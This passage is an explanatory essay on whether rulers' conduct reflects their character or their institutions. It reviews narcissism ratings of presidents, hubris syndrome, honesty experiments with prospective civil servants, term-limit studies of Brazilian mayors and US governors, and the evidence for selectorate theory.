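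A sixfold difference is very large, but only 19 presidents held office in those years. Each has a single personality score, so counting every year separately increases the number of disputes but not the number of personalities. Watts and colleagues also found that presidents have become more narcissistic over time. The Cold War, with its many confrontations between great powers, fell in the second half of Harden's period, so some of the correlation could come from narcissism and confrontations both increasing over time. Neuroscience News' *US Presidential Narcissism Linked to Longer Wars* reports that Harden's scores come from a dataset published in 2000. Watts and colleagues built on the same ratings, so the two projects share their evidence about character.

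### Reading the trait off the deed

The experts in these studies know what the leaders did. A historian may call a president vain because he dragged out a hopeless war. If a researcher then finds that vain presidents fight long wars, the finding only reflects how the historian judged vanity.

The bias need not be large to distort the results. Suppose that leaders who start wars and leaders who don't are equally narcissistic, with an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If raters add half a point to the score of each leader they know to have started a war, they create a false gap of one standard deviation, about as big as the gap in narcissism between the strongmen and the other candidates.

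It is especially hard to rate strongmen without being influenced by their reputations. Putin, Erdoğan, Orbán and Benjamin Netanyahu had each governed for more than a decade by the time the experts scored them. Nai and Toros did not tell the experts who counted as an autocrat, but they chose the 14 because observers commonly describe them that way, and the experts had presumably read the same observers. A single dimension, running from agreeable, calm and conscientious to narcissistic, callous and manipulative, also accounted for 53 percent of the variation in the scores. This could be a real pattern in personality, but it would also be expected if the experts, who on average placed themselves somewhat left of centre, mostly scored candidates by whether they approved of them.

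*Can anyone be objective about Donald Trump?*, by Nai and Maier, examines whether experts and the public can rate politicians without bias. Nai and Toros cite the close agreement between experts and students as a reason to trust expert ratings. This agreement rules out individual whims, but students follow the same news as experts, so both groups may still share a habit of judging a leader's character by results.

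A better answer is to assess character before office. Watts and colleagues used ratings of each president as he had been in the five years before he took power. This excludes any change that office produced, but it can't remove hindsight, since a biographer describing Nixon in 1967 still knows about Watergate. They also took their measures of performance from other sources, so the same person seldom rated both a president's personality and his performance. Only two of the 64 historians in one survey of presidential leadership had also rated personalities.

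Later events cannot change a leader's age, military record, or an interview he gave before taking office. Horowitz and Stam's findings are therefore less open to this objection than those about narcissism, although they reveal less about the leader's mind. Research on politicians' darker traits still relies mainly on outsiders' judgement. Of 40 studies published between 2002 and 2025, 80 percent used ratings by experts or laypeople, and half dealt with the United States. *Nuclear psychopathy?* (2025) also uses expert ratings to estimate psychopathic traits in Cold War leaders.

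### Hubris syndrome

The best-known version of the claim that office changes people comes from David Owen, a physician and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson. In 2009 they proposed hubris syndrome as a possible personality disorder that people acquire through holding power. Ordinary personality disorders begin by early adulthood, whereas hubris syndrome appears only after someone has held substantial power for some time. Owen (2010), in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, adds that it tends to fade once they no longer hold that power.

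Owen and Davidson listed 14 symptoms and required at least three for a diagnosis. Nine of the 14 overlap with recognized personality disorders, mainly the narcissistic one, and include contempt for advice and loss of contact with reality. At least one symptom has to come from the five they considered unique to the syndrome:

- identifying oneself with the nation or organization, so that its interests and one's own seem identical
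- speaking of oneself in the third person or as "we"
- an unshakable belief that history or God will vindicate one's actions
- restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness
- letting moral conviction about a policy override its practicality, cost or likely outcome

In a 2009 paper, David Owen and Jonathan Davidson examined the American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years and judged that five had hubris syndrome: David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

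Inferring traits from actions is a bigger problem for this diagnosis than for the narcissism ratings. Symptoms such as recklessness and disregard for practicality describe decisions, so an observer who thinks the Iraq war was reckless already has much of the basis for diagnosing Blair and Bush. A diagnosis based on the war can't then explain the war. Selectorate theorists use the same circular reasoning when they infer the size of a coalition from patronage. Owen was also not a detached observer, since he had led a rival party while Thatcher was prime minister. Because the diagnosis requires only three of 14 symptoms, two leaders could both qualify without sharing any.

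Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, proposes a tighter definition of the syndrome, which would require that grandiosity, together with a trait such as recklessness or lack of planning, emerge or increase markedly after a person gains power or has overwhelming success. He argues that most people who develop the syndrome probably functioned well beforehand, because it is hard to win elections while showing open contempt for others. But he accepts that the most important difficulty is distinguishing the syndrome from a long-standing narcissistic personality. He knows of no systematic study of how the syndrome develops over time, and the anecdotes he has seen suggest that lack of self-criticism often persists, which fits poorly with Owen's view that hubris fades.

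Leaders' pronouns offer some evidence that doesn't require anyone to judge a policy. Researchers have compared how often leaders say "we" and "I", on the theory that hubristic leaders come to speak for the whole nation. Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022), in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, applied this idea to the spontaneous speech of Hungarian prime ministers. Selten counts their work among the studies that found a higher ratio of "we" to "I" in hubristic leaders. But a politician can have other reasons for saying "we", such as leading a party that dislikes self-promotion. In leadership trait analysis, by contrast, saying "I" and "my" counts towards self-confidence. The two methods measure different things, but the contrast shows how much the interpretation of a pronoun depends on the theory that connects it to a state of mind.

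### What would tell the two views apart

Psychological explanations predict that rulers who face the same coalition will behave differently. Selectorate theorists largely agree when the coalition is small. They disagree more about leaders with large coalitions, because the need for votes should push those leaders towards similar policies.

Harden's work on the length of wars addresses this case, because every American president needs a large coalition. Across 11 American wars, he found that more narcissistic presidents fought for longer. The result is fragile because there were so few wars. When he used a method that makes fewer assumptions about how long wars last, he found no statistically significant effect for any variable in most versions of the analysis, although narcissism often came closest to significance.

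He also compares Dwight Eisenhower with Nixon. Both were Republicans who inherited an unpopular war in Asia from a Democrat. Eisenhower reached an armistice in Korea within about six months of taking office, while Nixon, who scores much higher for narcissism, took four years to sign an agreement on Vietnam. But they faced different choices, because the front in Korea had barely moved for two years, whereas leaving Vietnam risked losing it. Selectorate theorists also expect leaders with large coalitions to try hard to win their wars, and Nixon won 49 states in 1972 while the war was still going on. His conduct therefore fits a concern for political survival about as well as a concern for his image.

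The claim about office also predicts that a ruler will change while his incentives stay the same. This is hard to test because incentives also change with time in office. Supporters learn whether a ruler keeps his promises, and rivals give up or grow stronger. Bueno de Mesquita observes that leaders provide less to the public the longer they stay, but this could reflect either contempt for the public or simply a more secure hold on power. Hubris that fades after a leader steps down is no better as evidence, because he loses the incentives of office at the same time.

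One useful test is whether the change serves the ruler's own survival. Hubris should lead a ruler to damage his position by ignoring warnings and staking his office on a bad plan, whereas a ruler who cuts public spending because his supporters have nowhere else to go is taking advantage of his position. Thatcher persisted with the poll tax, an unpopular local tax, against the advice of some of her own ministers, and her party removed her in 1990 after 11 years in power. A single case proves little, particularly one picked for how it ended. Selten suggests following successful young politicians and business people over time, and asking a panel of experts to track heads of government who have held office for more than eight or ten years. The first study could record people's personalities before they gained power and before anyone knew how they would use it.

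Even if office does change people, institutions may influence how much. In The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, Owen recommends that leaders keep a "toe-holder", someone close enough to pull them back when they get carried away. He takes the term from Louis Howe, an adviser to Franklin Roosevelt. An adviser can do this only if contradicting the leader is reasonably safe, and few people will try if the ruler can replace anyone in the inner circle at will.

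## The selection view: institutions decide who comes to rule

Supporters of the selection view accept that character drives much of what rulers do, but they think institutions matter largely because they determine which kinds of people reach office and which keep it. For example, a ruler who can replace anyone in the inner circle also shapes the pool from which the next ruler will come.

### Selecting and sanctioning

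Democratic voters select politicians at every election, and they can also sanction poor performance, though it is hard to do both fully. Fearon (1999) draws this distinction in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*. Voters who select keep whoever is likely to do better next term, while those who sanction dismiss anyone who did badly in the last one, so that politicians will fear dismissal.

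An example with invented numbers shows why. A politician serves one term, then faces an election for a second and final term. Each unit of effort benefits the voters by 1 and leaves a selfish politician worse off by 1. A second term is worth 8 to him, and he will make no effort in it because he has no further election to win. If all politicians are selfish, the voters know that whoever wins will do nothing, so they lose nothing by dismissing the incumbent. They can therefore credibly demand 8 units of effort in return for a second term, and they will get it.

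Now suppose that one politician in ten is public-spirited and always delivers 5. If voters still demanded 8, an incumbent who delivered 5 would reveal that he was public-spirited. Voters would then want to keep him, because a challenger would deliver only 0.5 on average. An incumbent who delivered 8 would reveal that he was selfish and would deliver nothing if re-elected. Politicians can foresee this, so nobody delivers 8. The selfish ones deliver 5 to pass as public-spirited, and voters re-elect them because an incumbent who has delivered 5 is at least as likely to be public-spirited as an unknown challenger.

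The voters now get 5 in the first term and 0.5 on average in the second, or 5.5 in total, compared with 8 when every politician was selfish. If they could commit to dismissing anyone who delivered less than 8, they would get 7.75. But by election day they can improve only the second term. They give up some sanctioning because carrying out the threat would mean dismissing the person they most want to keep.

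Strong incentives also make character harder to see, since the selfish politicians in the example behave just like the public-spirited one until they are safe. Smart and Sturm (2013) argue that term limits can serve voters even though elections discipline politicians, partly because a politician with less to gain from re-election has less reason to pretend. If a second term were worth only 4, no selfish politician would spend 5 to win it, and voters would know after one term which kind of politician they had elected. In this short example they would lose more than that knowledge is worth, because nine first terms out of ten would produce nothing.

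### Who wants the job

Voters can choose only among the people who stand for office, just as a ministry can hire only from the people who apply. Researchers know more about applicants to the civil service than about would-be rulers, because there are far more applicants and they are willing to take part in experiments.

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, studied 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore, India. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and earned half a rupee for every point they reported. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but honest totals average 147, and an honest student would get 164 or more only about one time in twenty. Half the students reported totals that high, and about a third reported totals that an honest student would reach one time in a hundred.

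Students who reported one standard deviation more points were 4.2 percentage points more likely to prefer a government job. Students who kept more for themselves in a separate game, in which they split 50 rupees with a charity, were also more likely to prefer one. Ability was unrelated to both honesty and job preference, so a harder entrance exam would not change the proportion of dishonest people among those hired.

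To test whether cheating at dice predicts cheating in office, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses, with sweets as the reward, and compared the results with two years of surprise visits to their health centres. Nurses who reported above-median totals were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent without leave. Their totals did not predict the attendance of doctors at the same centres, which suggests that the task measured something about the nurses rather than how well their clinics were run. However, nurses who had served longer in government also reported higher totals. Honest nurses may have left, or government service may have made the others less honest, which would fit the psychological view of office.

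The pattern reverses in Denmark, which regularly ranks as the least corrupt country in the world. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number from 1 to 6, watched a die roll on the screen, and only then reported the guess, winning 2 kroner if it matched. An honest student would be right about 6.7 times. Barfort and colleagues converted the number of reported matches, Y, into an estimated cheat rate:

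cheat rate = (6/5) × (Y/40 − 1/6)

A student who reported 20 matches, for example, has an estimated cheat rate of 40 percent. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36 percent of the time on average, compared with 46 percent for other students.

A simple model by Hanna and Wang can accommodate both countries. A person applies to the government if

k + g(P, C) > f(A)

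where k is the government wage, f(A) is what someone of ability A can earn in a private firm, and g is the extra satisfaction or income from government work. That extra rises with public spirit, P, and with willingness to cheat, C. Where officials can easily take bribes, g is large for dishonest people and they apply. Where they can't, dishonest people have less reason to apply, and if they care a lot about money they will go where the pay is better.

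Danish graduates in these fields start on about 5,000 kroner a month less in government than in private firms. Barfort and colleagues asked the students to choose between the two sectors at various pay gaps. Students who chose the public sector even when private jobs paid 20,000 kroner more cheated 12 percentage points less than those who didn't. At the actual gap of 5,000, the difference was 9 points, and it reversed once the public sector paid at least 10,000 more. Raising officials' pay is a standard remedy for corruption because it gives them more to lose, but in Denmark it might also attract less honest officials.

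This is the best evidence here that an institution can select people by character, since only the pay changed and the students stayed the same. But the choices were hypothetical, and only 29 percent of the invited students took part. The result also doesn't explain the contrast with India. Pay, the chance of bribes, the status of officials and much else differ between the two countries, and Barfort and colleagues could not vary how corrupt students thought the Danish state was. If corruption itself attracts dishonest applicants, each country may keep recruiting the kind of civil servants it already has.

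### Separating the incentive from the person

Term limits help researchers separate incentives from selection because they end the prospect of re-election at a fixed time, whatever the official is like.

Since a 1997 constitutional amendment, Brazilian mayors have been able to run for a second consecutive term. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about a week. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used the auditors' reports to calculate what share of the audited federal money was linked to rigged procurement, diverted funds or inflated invoices. In one town, officials posted calls for bids on school lunches an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother responded in time.

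The share stolen was 5.5 percent under 270 first-term mayors, who could run again, and 7.4 percent under 206 second-term mayors, who couldn't. After adjusting for differences among the mayors and among their towns, Ferraz and Finan estimate that the prospect of re-election reduces theft by 27 percent. Their earlier 2007 version estimated a larger reduction of 36 percent (reported as a share 57 percent higher under mayors in their last term).

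Second-term mayors have already won re-election, so they differ from first-term mayors in more than their incentives. Comparing the two groups exaggerates the effect of incentives if voters reward political skill and skilful politicians are also better at stealing, but understates it if voters remove mayors who steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared second-term mayors with the first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and the result held.

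The towns might also differ, so the researchers looked at those where the incumbent had barely won or barely lost in 2000. Because luck largely decides such close races, the two groups of towns should be much alike. The result held again.

They could not completely rule out that mayors learn to steal with practice. But first-term mayors with just as much political experience still stole less, and there was no similar gap in administrative failings that voters seldom notice, such as badly stored medicines. If mayors simply became more careless or corrupt with time, both theft and these failings should have increased.

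Under their theory, the possibility of re-election should restrain mayors most where voters are well informed, yet the effect was largest in towns without local media, at 9 percentage points, and small in towns with media or a public prosecutor. Perhaps journalists and prosecutors also restrain mayors in their last term, which would reduce the difference that possible re-election makes.

Incentives do affect how much mayors steal, but they leave most of the differences between mayors unexplained. The summary figures imply that the stolen share had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across municipalities, while the gap between first-term and second-term mayors was 1.9 points. Whether a mayor could run again therefore accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. The rest includes differences between towns and luck in what auditors found, as well as character. Still, mayors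 who can't be re-elected no longer need votes, and if that need were all that had kept them honest, one would expect the stolen share in their last term to be much higher than 7.4 percent.

The Brazilian study tries to remove the effect of selection, while Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) set out to measure it in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*. (This is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not the selectorate theorist Bruce.) They used data from 1950 to 2000 on 14 American states that changed from allowing governors one consecutive term to allowing two. The change produced three kinds of governor: first-term governors who couldn't run again, first-term governors who could, and second-term governors who couldn't.

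First-term governors have all won the same number of elections, so a difference between those who can and can't run again should come from the incentive to seek reelection. No governor who is barred from running again has that incentive, so a difference between those in their first and second terms should come from competence. The table shows how the other governors compared with first-term governors who couldn't run again.

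| Outcome | First term, can run again (incentives) | Second term, can't run again (competence) |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per head | 4.7 percent lower | 4.0 percent lower |
| State taxes per head | 3.8 percent lower | 3.0 percent lower |
| State borrowing cost | 0.058 percentage points lower | 0.068 percentage points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 percentage points higher, not significant |

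The two effects are about the same size, and they explain an older puzzle. The economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case had found that governors who couldn't run again taxed and spent more than those who could, but that this difference faded over the decades. As states moved to two-term limits, more of the governors who couldn't run again had already been reelected once, and their greater competence offset their weaker incentives.

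"Competence" here, however, reflects both selection and experience, because voters remove weak governors and the survivors have had four more years to learn the job. Alt and colleagues cannot separate the two effects, because nobody gets a second term of experience without winning re-election. In states with two-term limits or none, governors who later won re-election had nearly 0.7 points higher growth in their first term, when all had equal experience in office, than those who lost or withdrew. But effort, as well as talent, could have produced that gap.

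The reform could also have attracted better candidates, since two terms are worth more than one. Governors' previous political experience rose by slightly less than two years, but the increase was not statistically significant. Some states may also have changed the law because they liked their current governor, but when the researchers excluded governors who were in office at the time, the estimates stayed the same or grew.

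The choice of outcomes is a larger problem for the present question. Alt and colleagues count low taxes and spending as good performance because American voters tend to reward governors for them. Selectorate theorists would want to know what the money bought, but a governor who cut waste would score the same on the first two rows of the table as one who cut schools.

### Selection without elections

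Autocracies also select people, but for different qualities. A popular and capable deputy is useful to a ruler but could also replace them, so an insecure ruler has reason to promote people with no following of their own. Officials who speak frankly or show ambition early may not survive to compete for the top job, and those who do are likely to be good at hiding what they want. Seizing power from outside, as rebels do, favours risk-takers instead.

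Even a mild filter can have a large effect if it is applied repeatedly. Suppose that one junior official in ten is ruthless, and that at each of four promotions half of the ruthless officials advance but only a quarter of the others. The ratio of ruthless officials to others doubles each time, so it rises sixteenfold, and 64 percent of the officials at the top are ruthless. An observer who met only the leaders might conclude that power had corrupted them, even though no official in the example changed.

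This is much harder to test than the honesty of students. Researchers would need to know the character of the officials who lost as well as those who won, and the losers are often dead, in exile or unwilling to talk.

Selectorate theorists can accept all of this and still argue that the need to survive in office leaves little room for differences in character to show. On this account, coalition size also creates the filter, since a ruler who neglects the supporters he needs soon loses office to someone who doesn't. The number of supporters a ruler needs would then predict both what he has reason to do and what kind of person is likely to rule.

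The reply is weakest for small coalitions, which leave the ruler a surplus to spend, but it is also incomplete for large ones. Brazilian mayors all need a large share of the local vote, but the auditors found no corruption in about a fifth of the municipalities and a great deal in some others.

Selection may nevertheless support one of the theory's most criticized assumptions, that rulers want above all to stay in office. Politicians who care more about something else will tend to lose to those who put office first, so the assumption could be roughly true of long-serving rulers even if it is false of people in general. But the theory could then predict rulers' conduct correctly even if no ruler had adjusted to incentives. The two explanations make different predictions when the institutions change and the ruler stays. If incentives explain his conduct, it should change almost at once, whereas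 if the old system selected him for his character, he should go on much as before until someone removes him.

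## Does coalition size predict public goods?

Selectorate theorists expect governments with large winning coalitions to provide more public goods. Testing this across countries requires a figure for W, the number of supporters a ruler cannot do without, in each country. No country publishes that number, so researchers have to estimate it from things they can observe, and much of the disagreement about the evidence comes from how they estimate it.

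### The first measure

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors estimated W in *The Logic of Political Survival* from existing data on political regimes, mainly the Polity dataset, which scores how democratic each country's institutions are. A country received one point for each of four features: a government not run by the military, some competition in choosing the chief executive, a chief executive's post open to people outside a ruling family, and stable parties that compete freely. Dividing the total by four gives a W of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so India's score of 0.75 means it had three of the four features. S took only three values, depending on whether a country had a legislature and whether anyone elected it. The theorists themselves described these measures as crude.

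Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, write that the book reported that countries with large coalitions spent more on health and education, immunised more children, had better access to clean water and grew faster. The book estimated that going from the smallest coalition to the largest reduced illiteracy by 20 to 40 percent and added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy.

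Most countries with large coalitions are democracies, and many are rich. Either fact might explain why their people are healthier and better educated, so the theorists controlled for democracy and income per head. Coalition size still seemed to matter, and more than democracy did.

### The dispute over democracy

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the theorists had not really controlled for either. Their criticism concerns regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while others stay fixed. W and democracy have a correlation of about 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. A regression can separate their effects only by using the cases in which they don't.

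The theorists had done something else. They first predicted each country's democracy score from its W and S. Then they subtracted the prediction from the actual score and used the remainder, called the residual, as their control. To see why this fails, leave S aside and write the outcome, y, as

y = a + bW + cD + e

where D is democracy, b and c are the true effects of W and D, and e is everything else. Now split democracy into a part that W predicts and a residual, v:

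D = g + hW + v

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = (a + cg) + (b + ch)W + cv + e

A regression that uses v in place of D therefore estimates the effect of W as b + ch, which includes all of democracy's effect that the two variables share. Leaving democracy out gives the same estimate, because v is unrelated to W by construction and so cannot change W's coefficient. Suppose W has no effect (b = 0), democracy raises the outcome by 10 (c = 10), and the two rise together one for one (h = 1). The estimated effect of W would then be 10. Clarke and Stone confirmed this with the theorists' own data on government spending, where the coefficient on W was 7.76 both with the democracy residuals in the regression and with no control for democracy.

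Selectorate theory predicts that total government spending will rise with W, the size of the winning coalition. The published coefficient was 2.32, so governments with the largest coalitions spent 2.32 percentage points more of GDP than those with the smallest. When Clarke and Stone replaced the residuals for democracy and income with the actual figures, the coefficient became −4.47. Both coefficients are statistically significant, so the corrected result contradicts the theory.

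Income had gone through the same procedure as democracy, and correcting this accounts for much of the reversal. Clarke and Stone's figures for another outcome, the national savings rate, make it possible to separate the effects of the two corrections.

| Estimate for savings | Coefficient on W |
|---|---|
| As published | 12.64 |
| Corrected for democracy only | 20.46 |
| Corrected for democracy and income | −2.58 |

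Correcting for income reversed the theorists' result. Correcting for democracy alone would have strengthened it. But the theory also predicts that large coalitions make countries richer. If that is right, holding income fixed removes one way that W affects savings or spending, so the corrected coefficient understates its full effect. Wealth may also help countries become and stay democratic, and then leaving income out would exaggerate the effect of W. These regressions can't show whether the wealth or the large coalition came first.

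Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 coefficients from the book's two main empirical chapters. Of these, 28 lost statistical significance and 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70, including at least 31 of the 37 that survived. The life expectancy estimate was more than four times too large, and the corrected gain is at most about 3.4 years. The theorists' most important results, including those on economic growth and total spending, did not survive. A few others grew stronger, including those for trade, investment, the number of doctors and measles immunisation.

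The data cannot be used to test the loyalty norm (W/S) separately from coalition size (W), because the two have a correlation of 0.99.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of the residuals but rejected the conclusion. They ran new tests without residuals, controlling for the elements of democracy that W does not include. W had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, W explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

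Clarke and Stone tested whether W adds anything to a full measure of democracy, whereas Morrow and colleagues tested which part of democracy best predicts policy. The best predictor seems to be the part that W captures, such as competition for the top job. This supports selectorate theory only if such competition works by increasing the number of supporters a ruler needs. Competition could also improve schools and clinics by showing governments what people want, or by removing incompetent ministers. Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical after the reply. They cite a separate study by Hanson, which found only weak and inconsistent evidence that W affects public goods beyond what ordinary measures of political rights and competition capture.

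### A finer measure from expert ratings

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, replaced the five-step scale with a continuous one. They built it from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project in which thousands of experts rate countries' political institutions, in many cases as far back as 1789. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, list its four components:

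- the independence of the body that runs elections
- the independence of opposition parties from the regime
- the absence of barriers to political parties
- the openness of succession, which is low if leaders come to power by inheritance, through the army or through a single ruling party

To combine them, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measure how far a country is above or below the average on each component, in standard deviations, and take the mean of the four figures, w. They then rescale it so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

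W = (w − lowest w) / (highest w − lowest w)

To use invented numbers, a country one standard deviation above average on two components and average on the other two has a w of 0.5. If w ranged from −2 to 1.5 in the data, the country's W would be 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared how well the new W and eight widely used indicators of regime type predict 30 measures of what governments provide. They used the Akaike information criterion, which scores how well a model fits the data after a penalty for complexity, and the Vuong test, which shows whether one model fits better than another by more than chance would explain. The new W generally did best among all countries, among democracies alone and among non-democracies alone. The last two results are the most useful, because a simple contrast between democracy and dictatorship could not have produced them.

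A country's history or geography might still make it both more democratic and better governed. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) reduced this problem by comparing each of 165 countries with itself in different years between 1970 and 2019. When coalition size (W) rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the provision of public goods rose by about two fifths of a standard deviation. Between a leader's first and tenth years in office, it fell by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Any change that time in office causes in leaders seems to affect public goods much less than a change of institutions does.

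The same rise in W also increased total rewards, which Melnick and colleagues define as the sum of public goods, opportunities for corruption and freedom of assembly, by roughly one standard deviation. Their coefficients imply that about four fifths of this increase came from freedom of assembly. Opposition parties can hardly be independent where people may not assemble, so this part of the result comes close to using one measure of democracy to predict another.

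The finding about public goods is less circular, but it relies on V-Dem's experts to measure both coalition size and public goods. The outcome is a rating of how fairly public services reach different political groups. Experts who admire a government may rate both its services and its elections too highly.

### Where coalition size and democracy should differ

None of the new measure's components is a count of people. An independent election commission makes it likely that a ruler needs many supporters, but it is also a sign of an honest civil service, which could provide good public services for reasons unrelated to coalition size. The new measure outperformed eight rival indicators, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a better measure of democracy might have outperformed them too.

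A sharper test would compare countries that are equally democratic but have coalitions of different sizes. *The Logic of Political Survival*, quoted in *Building Blocks of Politics*, an essay on the theory, describes such a case. In a two-party parliamentary system where the leading candidate in each district wins the seat, a prime minister needs half of the legislators and each legislator needs half of the local voters, so a quarter of the voters is enough. Under proportional representation, a majority government needs about half. If coalition size is what matters, Sweden should provide more public goods than Britain, even though both are full democracies.

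The 2003 data did not distinguish between these systems. Clarke and Stone tried a different measure of W/S, which they considered more appropriate. It came from Bingham Powell's work on elections and was further removed from the original regime scores. Only 2 results supported the theory, those for income and openness to trade, while 10 significantly contradicted it and 17 were insignificant.

### Counting votes in Tanzania

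In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated coalition size (W) from votes instead of regime ratings. The ruling party, Chama Cha Mapinduzi (CCM), came first in all 119 districts in the 2005 presidential election. Because CCM needed only one vote more than the runner-up to win a district, they used the runner-up's total as W. In about half of the districts, this was less than 10 percent of the selectorate. The districts shared a president and national institutions, so differences in the ruler's character cannot explain why the government treated them differently.

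The table shows what their estimates imply for a district with twice as large a W.

| Outcome | Classified as | Change when W doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of receiving vouchers for maize seed | Private good | 38 percent lower |
| Value of vouchers, in districts that got them | Private good | 20 percent lower |
| Road building as a share of the district budget | Private good | 0.2 percentage points lower |
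| Share of homes with electricity | Public good | 33 percent higher |
| Health facilities per head | Public good | 14 percent higher |
| Infant mortality | Public good | 5 percent lower |
| Income inequality | Public good if low | 2 percent lower |
| Education as a share of the district budget | Public good | No significant change |

(Bueno de Mesquita and Smith print some larger figures, such as 69 percent for the vouchers, because they read the coefficient itself as the effect of a doubling.)

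The voucher result is the most persuasive evidence. The government presented the vouchers as help for poor farmers, but a district's poverty had no significant effect on whether it received any. The road result is more doubtful. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count roads as private goods because construction contracts offer opportunities for graft, though they acknowledge that everyone can use a road. If roads were counted as public goods, the result would go against the theory.

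W in this study also measures the strength of the opposition. Opposition voters may be more common in towns, where power lines and clinics are easier to provide. The estimate for electricity adjusts for a district's population but not its population density. The data come from one election, so some of these differences could predate the government that won it.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also report that the CCM's own vote usually had no significant effect, and take this as evidence against the idea that parties reward districts for their overall support. But the CCM's vote correlates at 0.93 with population, which most of the regressions control for. This leaves little independent variation from which to estimate the vote's effect, so the comparison with W is uneven.

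Their account of Tanzania's parliament shows how much a regime score can miss. A majority took 162 of 323 votes. The president could rely on 16 members who were appointed or came from Zanzibar, and each party received a share of 75 reserved seats for women in proportion to the 232 seats filled by direct election. The number of directly elected members the president's party needed, X, follows from

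X + 75(X/232) + 16 = 162

which gives 111 after rounding up. The party actually won about 96 more than that, which brought it further reserved seats. The president then needed the votes of only about 80 directly elected members, which is roughly how many had received posts in the government. An election landslide had reduced the number of elected politicians the president had to please.

### Ethnic groups and polluted air

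Bormann and Hug, in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, propose measuring the selectorate (S) and the winning coalition (W) by ethnic groups' shares of the population. The selectorate consists of all groups that do not suffer political discrimination, and the winning coalition consists of those represented in government. In a country whose three groups make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the population, if the smallest group faces discrimination and only the largest governs, S is 80 percent and W is 50 percent.

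This measure does not depend on elections, so it can distinguish among dictatorships that Polity would score alike. However, it treats a whole ethnic group as part of the coalition even if only a few of its leaders have influence or receive benefits. A president who rewards only 20 families from the majority group would appear to depend on half the country.

Clean air is a useful test of the theory because a government can't easily reserve it for supporters. In a 2015 study of air pollution, Xun Cao and Hugh Ward found that state capacity and political stability matter as well as coalition size. A government that needs millions of votes may want to limit emissions but lack the inspectors to enforce the limits, and leaders who expect to lose power soon have little reason to pay for improvements that will take years.

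### Growth under narrow coalitions in East Asia

The hardest cases for the theory are East Asian governments that depended on few people and still delivered growth and schooling. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) compares Taiwan, South Korea, North Korea, China and Vietnam. South Korea and Taiwan repressed their workers for decades, but they also invested in education and infrastructure and grew extremely fast. In the 2003 data, China, Vietnam and North Korea had identical and almost constant values of W (the size of the winning coalition) and S (the size of the selectorate). Yet China and Vietnam abandoned central planning and grew rapidly, while North Korea's economy declined and the country suffered a famine. Based on their W scores, the Philippines should have grown considerably faster than Taiwan or South Korea between 1950 and 1970, but it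 grew more slowly.

Selectorate theorists can reply that rulers with small coalitions may use their surplus well or badly. Results should then vary more among autocracies than among democracies. Gallagher and Hanson cite research by Almeida and Ferreira that found both the best and the worst economic performances under authoritarian governments. But this reply attributes the success of four East Asian economies to their rulers' inclinations, and Gallagher and Hanson think the politics of those economies can explain it.

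Part of their explanation is fear of people outside the selectorate. South Korea and Taiwan faced communist rivals that claimed their territory, and neither had oil or other resources that could support an elite without a productive economy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added revolution to selectorate theory, but their model treats schools and freedom of speech as parts of a single public good, so a ruler facing unrest must expand both or cut both. East Asian rulers built schools and silenced critics at the same time. When Chinese state firms laid off over 30 million people between 1997 and 2001, officials often paid protesting workers the wages and pensions they were owed and arrested the organisers.

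Gallagher and Hanson also object to the assumption that all members of the selectorate want the same things. In South Korea and Taiwan, land reform had removed the old landed elites, and the governments' main allies were industrialists, who gained from growth. In China, Deng Xiaoping's reforms let provincial officials profit from decentralisation, and the party began to judge local officials mainly by economic growth and foreign investment. Vietnam's reformers divided provinces in a way that brought more of their allies into the party's Central Committee. Policy did not change in any of these cases because the ruler came to need many more supporters. The only notable enlargement at the top of the Chinese system in these years came in 2002, long after the reforms had begun, when the Politburo Standing Committee grew from seven members to nine.

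These cases are good evidence that small coalitions can produce broad prosperity, but they include some of the world's fastest-growing economies, so they don't show how often it happens. The argument about composition also risks being circular, because inferring from a country's growth that its elite favoured development doesn't explain the growth. China's promotion rules are better evidence because researchers can observe them separately from growth. They are also an institutional explanation, since even officials who cared only about their careers would have had reason to seek growth.

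### Who keeps a regime in power

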